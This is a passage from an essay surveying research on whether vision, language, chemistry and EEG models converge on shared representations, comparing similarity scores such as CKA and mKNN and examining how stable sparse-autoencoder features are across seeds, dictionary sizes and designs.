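The two percentages differ because CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which representations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with language models using only the three strongest directions in each, the rank correlation was 0.75. Adding all the other directions lowered it to 0.55. For two vision models, or two language models, adding them made almost no difference. The weaker directions therefore contain real structure that models of one kind share with each other but not with models of the other kind.

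Koepke and colleagues summarize this as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure, but that division is probably too simple. Broad categories account for much of what the models share. Within single classes, however, where only fine differences remain, the same study found that vision and language models reached 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling in rank correlation, more than for all photographs together.

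Koepke and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of up to 0.82 with detailed captions for the original 1,024 images, so a low CKA trend after calibration is not evidence that global structure is absent. Nobody has established whether global agreement keeps growing as models improve.

### Where a score resembles a scheme

Choosing a similarity score resembles choosing a scheme in physics, at least for some parts of the measurement. Different choices of clipping, layers and calibration are different ways to measure one property, so they should not affect the conclusion. If a trend reverses when we stop clipping, we should treat the trend as an artifact until someone explains the reversal. The ratio k/m resembles the energy at which physicists quote the strong coupling. Shi and colleagues found that scores for k = 10 and k = 100 agree to within 4 percent at the same k/m, so we can compare mKNN scores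 across collections only if we know this ratio.

Choosing between mKNN and CKA is unlike choosing between coarse-graining schemes. We can translate exactly between two schemes, but no formula can convert an mKNN of 0.135 into a CKA, because mKNN discards the distances. Sound schemes must also agree on critical exponents, whereas mKNN can rise with model size when CKA doesn't, because the two scores measure different properties. Finally, some similarity scores are stricter than others, which isn't true of exact schemes.

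The invariant to look for is therefore a result that holds for one criterion, such as the order of all distances, under every reasonable choice of layers, preprocessing and calibration. Such a result is a closer counterpart of scheme independence than one on which all scores agree. The trend in mKNN has held under some of these choices, and the trend in CKA has held under fewer.

### A measurement that would settle the global question

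Herbst and colleagues used good captions but a neighbor score. When Koepke and colleagues tested the trend in newer models with global scores, they used the terse Wikipedia captions. The next step is to combine the good captions with the global scores, and the results so far suggest how.

The score should have a chance level of zero for every layer, so that researchers don't need a threshold. A corrected version of CKA has this property. For 1,024 inputs, its values for shuffled pairs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06 in the four families above. Researchers should also report the rank correlation of distances, because CKA depends heavily on a few directions. They should choose the layers using one set of images, measure similarity on another, and report the results with and without clipping.

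A test of convergence should compare vision and language models as both improve, with at least five sizes in each family. Five sizes can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect trend would rarely occur by chance. The captions should have about 250 words, since longer ones add little. Each similarity score should be divided by the score for two equally capable models of the same kind, because all models might become more alike for reasons unrelated to photographs and text.

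Global structure converges if this ratio rises toward 1 as the models improve, even after we remove the three strongest directions from every model. If it rises only with those directions included, the models are converging on broad categories. If it levels off well below 1 for both kinds of model, the platonic representation hypothesis is wrong about global structure, at least for images and text. If the result depends on clipping, the measurement is inconclusive.

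Such a test could help assess the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in a space named after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. A rotation preserves every distance, so this would be agreement near the top of the ranking. Two further questions are whether the agreement extends beyond the strongest directions and whether it grows with capability.

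Even a clear failure would leave room for shared concepts, because two models with different distances can still allow the same linear readouts.

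## Whether agreement survives changes of data, goal and extraction tool

Published models usually differ in training data, goal and design at once, so a similarity score can't show which difference mattered. Physicists look for artifacts by changing one choice at a time, as Ball and colleagues did with the shape of the cutoff. Researchers can test learned concepts the same way, by changing the training data, the goal or the extraction tool.

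### Models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters that lists its atoms and bonds. Others take the positions of the atoms in space, and most of these are trained to predict the arrangement's energy and the forces on the atoms. The main similarity score counted only near neighbors in the models' representations.

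On small molecules, some string models and position models agreed more than the best pairs of vision and language models do. A string leaves out the atoms' positions, but the test molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds nearly determined where the atoms were. Both kinds of model therefore received almost the same information, which is the condition under which Huh and colleagues expect convergence. General-purpose language models given the strings also aligned strongly with the chemistry models that read strings.

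For familiar materials, the models' similarity depended more on their training data than on their design. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model, which differ in design, were more alike when both were trained on the OMat24 dataset than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. More accurate models were also more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. This trend could reflect convergence, but shared data could also explain it. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, as were most of the position models, and the test materials came from OMat24 too, so training on that dataset could make a model both accurate and similar to UMA Medium. The trend also appeared within model families as model size increased, which is harder to explain by shared data.

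The pattern reversed on molecules from another dataset, OMol25, which were unlike anything most of the materials models had been trained on. Nearly all the models did poorly, and their representations contained almost the same limited information. They now clustered by design instead of by dataset. Agreement on near neighbors fell, while agreement on the overall arrangement rose. We would expect this if, for example, the representations captured little more than a molecule's size. They would all separate large molecules from small ones but differ in which molecules of similar size they placed close together.

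High agreement can therefore mean that models have missed the same things, which complicates one of the paper's results. Edamadaka and colleagues used a global score to measure convergence on small molecules, because these molecules were unfamiliar to many of the models. A high global score was also a sign of the collapse on OMol25, although on small molecules the score rose with accuracy.

### Before and after a decision

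Shi and colleagues made the cleanest change of goal so far. Their networks saw the same synthetic images but shared far fewer neighbors when their contrastive goals differed. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) instead varied the stage of processing within a model. They gave 14 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. In each model, they found the first layer from which a simple readout could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct, and treated it as the point of decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

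They conclude that the models share a way of encoding questions but not a way of reasoning about them. This is probably too strong, although the drop is large and appeared in nearly every pair of models. CKA depends on the gauge, and with thousands of coordinates, stretches that change no output can lower it greatly. The last layers also have to choose among each model's own tokens, and the models often gave different answers, with accuracies between 25 and 71 percent. A separate analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the drop occurs only near the very end. Fitting a linear map between two models on half of the questions and testing it on the rest would show how much of the drop comes from the gauge.

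The high figure for agreement before the decision also needs caution, because it may owe little to learning. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models in the same test. An untrained network still preserves some of the similarity between its inputs, so two questions that share many words will probably get similar vectors.

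The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). This resembles the result for unfamiliar molecules. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must do it similarly. They proposed this after seeing the result, but studies of other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic, could test it.

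### World models and brain recordings

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. They varied only the vision network that supplied the input, which stayed fixed during training. The models that used vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, mostly became more alike as they trained. The model that used a ResNet, an older design, remained unlike the others.

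In the maze, the ResNet predictor was the least similar to the reference model, even though it succeeded 76 percent of the time, more often than three predictors that used larger versions of DINOv2 (72 to 74 percent). Low capability therefore probably doesn't explain its failure to converge there, though it may in the other four environments, where the ResNet predictor did worst. Even with the same world and the same goal, the input network still affected how similar the predictors became, at least within the training time that Li and colleagues observed.

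In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record from the scalp, using recordings from six people watching a television series. Models that were more useful for predicting standard EEG measurements were more similar to models from other families, by both mKNN and CKA. Larger models were not consistently more similar. When compared with language models that read descriptions of the scenes, better EEG models had higher CKA but not consistently higher mKNN. Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite for vision and language. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that local structure is always what converges.

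### Dogs, or whatever occurs with dogs

Suppose two models agree perfectly, and each has an internal state that becomes active for photographs of dogs. If nearly every dog in the training data wears a collar, the state might represent dogs or collars, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this difficulty to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a horse in poor light also triggers the state. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the system has made no mistake, even though we would like to say it mistook a horse for a dog. Correlation alone also doesn't determine whether the state represents the dog or an intermediate cause, such as the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina.

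One reply is that a state's content depends on its function. In animals, evolution supplies the function, so a state that helped an animal's ancestors respond to predators is about predators. The usual counterexample is Swampman, an exact copy of a person that a lightning strike creates by accident. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this theory his thoughts would not be about anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* favors the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning, so a trained network could have them. Researchers would then have to study what later parts of a network do with a state as well as what activates it.

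Usama and Chang ran roughly this kind of test. They trained a readout on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied it to another model. The readout was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's activations changed only 1.5 percent of its answers, or 5.5 percent on a larger set of questions. They conclude that the models share information about correctness that has little effect on their answers. But the readout's advantage of about three percentage points suggests that there was little shared information to remove.

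This objection is also a reason to choose the data carefully. Photographs of dogs without collars and cats with collars would distinguish a dog detector from a collar detector. Two collar detectors would still agree on these photographs, but they would fail to pick out the dogs. Independent training data also helps, because if collars are common in one dataset and rare in the other, the two models are less likely to make the same mistake.

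### How a sparse autoencoder works

So far, the comparisons have used whole activation vectors. Someone looking for a particular concept needs a way to take those vectors apart, and single neurons are a poor guide because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here x is the model's activation vector for one token. The list f is usually much longer than x, but the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. The second equation uses the remaining entries to build x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that feature in x. Training makes the error |x − x̂|² small while keeping f sparse. One way to keep f sparse is to penalize its total activity. Another is the TopK design, which keeps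 only the k largest entries.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates. One of their dictionaries has 12,288 features, of which about 44 are active for a typical token. The training doesn't refer to concepts, and researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it. They hope that the simplest way to assemble the activations will use the same pieces as the model does.

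### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. This is close to the experiment *Elementary condensation* proposes to test Eisenstat's theorem. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

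Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each, trained on the same small language model from different random seeds, shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the overlap was 30 percent. Even with nine seeds for the small model, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Each comparison used the same language model throughout, so the disagreement comes entirely from the extraction tool. Longer training reduced the disagreement, and larger dictionaries increased it.

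One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. This description predicted its activity well, so not all of the unshared features were noise. The feature's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other dictionary might never have learned that the model's activations contain this information.

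Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They found that 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's and their dictionaries were smaller, so we can't compare the two studies' percentages directly. Removing some of the stable features harmed GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

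When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds. Automatic descriptions of those features could still get high scores, so a convincing description is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept, and a feature's reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### The same plane, different arrows

Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which lies in a plane. Suppose an autoencoder has three features to spend on that plane, and two runs choose these directions:

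| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| Second run | 60° | 180° | 300° |

Either set can reproduce every point on the circle by adding positive amounts of at most two features. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the two runs share no features, although their features span exactly the same plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the general case, in which a group of features, rather than any single one, captures a curved concept because the directions together span a space that contains it.

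Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. A classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable features by their direction worked about as well on another. In an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

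The subspace seems to agree where single features do not, but in GPT-2 it is much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure, the unstable features spread over about 60 percent of the 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of a vector's squared length on average, so some of the overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they show how such instability can arise, but not that it always arises this way.

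### Changing the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" examines whether some dictionary size would give a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

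The larger dictionaries failed in another way, because some of their features were composites. Suppose the vector for a blue square is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary of three colors and three shapes reconstructs it with two active features and a total activity of 2. A dictionary with one feature for each of the nine colored shapes uses one active feature, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. If the dictionary has room for nine features, training will therefore favor "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the model handles color and shape separately.

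To look for composite features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained 55 percent of the variance among the original features, so we can translate fine features into coarser ones only partly.

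Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Physicists also choose their block size freely, but they know the critical exponents don't depend on it. It isn't clear what quantity would be similarly independent of dictionary size.

### Changing the design

An autoencoder's design also restricts which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed this for three popular designs. A ReLU autoencoder replaces negative entries of f with zero, and a JumpReLU autoencoder replaces entries below a learned threshold with zero. In both, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Neither can isolate a concept whose vectors lie in the middle of others, because no flat boundary separates them from the rest.

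Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points in a plane. They gave a score of 1 if a feature was active for exactly the points of one cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1 for a cluster at the edge but no more than 0.5 for one near the center. TopK had a different weakness. On five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each, it explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited all five. They also built an autoencoder that uses distances to learned landmarks, and it scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. They designed it with these difficulties in mind and don't claim that it is best in general.

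Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stability of the three designs on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each:

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Features in almost every run | Features in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU's features are the most reproducible across seeds, but this alone is not a good reason to choose it. Like the principle of minimal sensitivity, stability across seeds can't reveal an error that every scheme in a family makes. Every run of the ReLU design assumes flat boundaries, so the runs can agree with one another and still miss the same concepts.

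Runs can also agree because they started from the same weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of one proposed design, the archetypal autoencoder, to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. This probably helped other researchers match features between layers in that collection.

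### One dictionary for several models

If different models have the same concepts, a single dictionary should work for all of them. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) built one for four language models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so "feature 500" can be a different direction in each, but it should respond to the same text. The shared dictionary explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate dictionaries. When active features were selected separately for each model, the typical feature's activity correlated at about 0.79 between models.

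Training partly forces this agreement, because it rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing one model's activations from another model's feature activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a similar tool almost never finds features exclusive to one model, because the shared objective pushes every feature to be common across models. To counter this, the paper reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

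The experiments with seeds suggest that one model's activations allow many different dictionaries of similar quality. Joint training can therefore find one that suits all four models. The small loss in quality shows that the models can share a vocabulary, but not that separate analyses of each model would have led to the same one.

Adding a new model to a finished dictionary is a harder test. Ognev and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from a different company. The result was as good as a dictionary made for that model alone. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly connected a fifth language model to a dictionary trained on four others. For 590 selected features, the inputs that activated each feature most strongly in different models had a median overlap of 57 percent.

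The effects of shared features agree less well between models than their descriptions do. In SharedSAE, the clarity of a feature's description correlated at about 0.9 between models. Faithfulness, which measures whether changing the feature affects the output as the description suggests, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Two other scores of a feature's role correlated at 0.52 and 0.48. Models may therefore activate the same feature on the same text but use that feature differently. If content depends on use, as Shea holds, the feature may not mean quite the same thing in each model.

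Ognev and colleagues also encountered the problem of dogs and collars. They searched for 13 kinds of concept by comparing texts that differed in the concept, and they rejected features that followed an associated topic instead. Most of the candidate features failed their checks.

### Sorting the findings

Disagreements between seeds, dictionary sizes and autoencoder designs come from the extraction tool, because the model stays the same. The effects of training data on materials models, and of the ResNet on world models, come from the models, because the score was the same for all of them. The drop in CKA after a decision could come from the tool or the models.

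| Finding | Class | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Features that reappear in nearly every run | invariant under a change of seed | may depend on dictionary size and design |
| The subspace that unstable features span | invariant under a change of seed, tentatively | the subspace is large, and the evidence comes mostly from GPT-2 |
| Features that several models share | translatable | training rewards the match, and effects on output differ |
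| Fine features in terms of coarse ones | partly translatable | 45 percent of the variance is left over |
| Single unstable features | artifact | some may be rare concepts that other runs missed |
| The number of features for one concept | artifact | none, since it changes with dictionary size |
| Agreement on unfamiliar molecules | artifact of missing information | newer models may know more |
| Low CKA after a decision | undecided | nobody has removed the effect of the gauge |

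Researchers fitted all of these translations to data, unlike the conversions between quark masses.

### The experiment still missing

These studies vary the data or the goal, but none varies the two independently while keeping the world fixed. The string and position models of Edamadaka and colleagues come closest, because they describe the same molecules but were trained on different data with different goals. They also differ in design and input, so we can't tell which of these differences limits their agreement.

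Chemistry would suit a controlled test. One dataset could contain quantum calculations and the other laboratory measurements, because two datasets that rely on the same approximation also share its errors. The datasets would have no compounds in common. Some models would learn to predict a compound's energy and others the light it absorbs, since chemists can both calculate and measure these quantities. Two datasets and two goals make four kinds of model, and researchers would train several of each kind with each of two model designs.

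All the models would then process a third set of compounds. These should resemble both training sets, since models could agree on unfamiliar compounds only because none had learned to represent them well. Some should also break correlations that are common in the training data, as dogs without collars do. The researchers would compare distances, fit linear maps between models on half of the compounds and test them on the rest, and check whether readouts for known chemical properties work in every model. They would run the same tests on untrained networks to measure how much agreement comes from the inputs and the network design. They would also train several autoencoders per model to see how much disagreement the extraction tool introduces.

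If capable models converge on one representation, then models that differ in both data and goal should have nearly the same distances as two runs that share both, and the gap should shrink as the models improve. If concepts depend on goals, models that predict energy should resemble one another across the two datasets but differ from those that predict light absorption, even after the best linear map. If only invariant structure converges, the distances will differ, but linear maps and readouts will still work on compounds not used to fit them. Energy and light absorption both depend on a molecule's electrons, so even if models trained for these two goals agree, the researchers would have to repeat the test with goals that have less in common.
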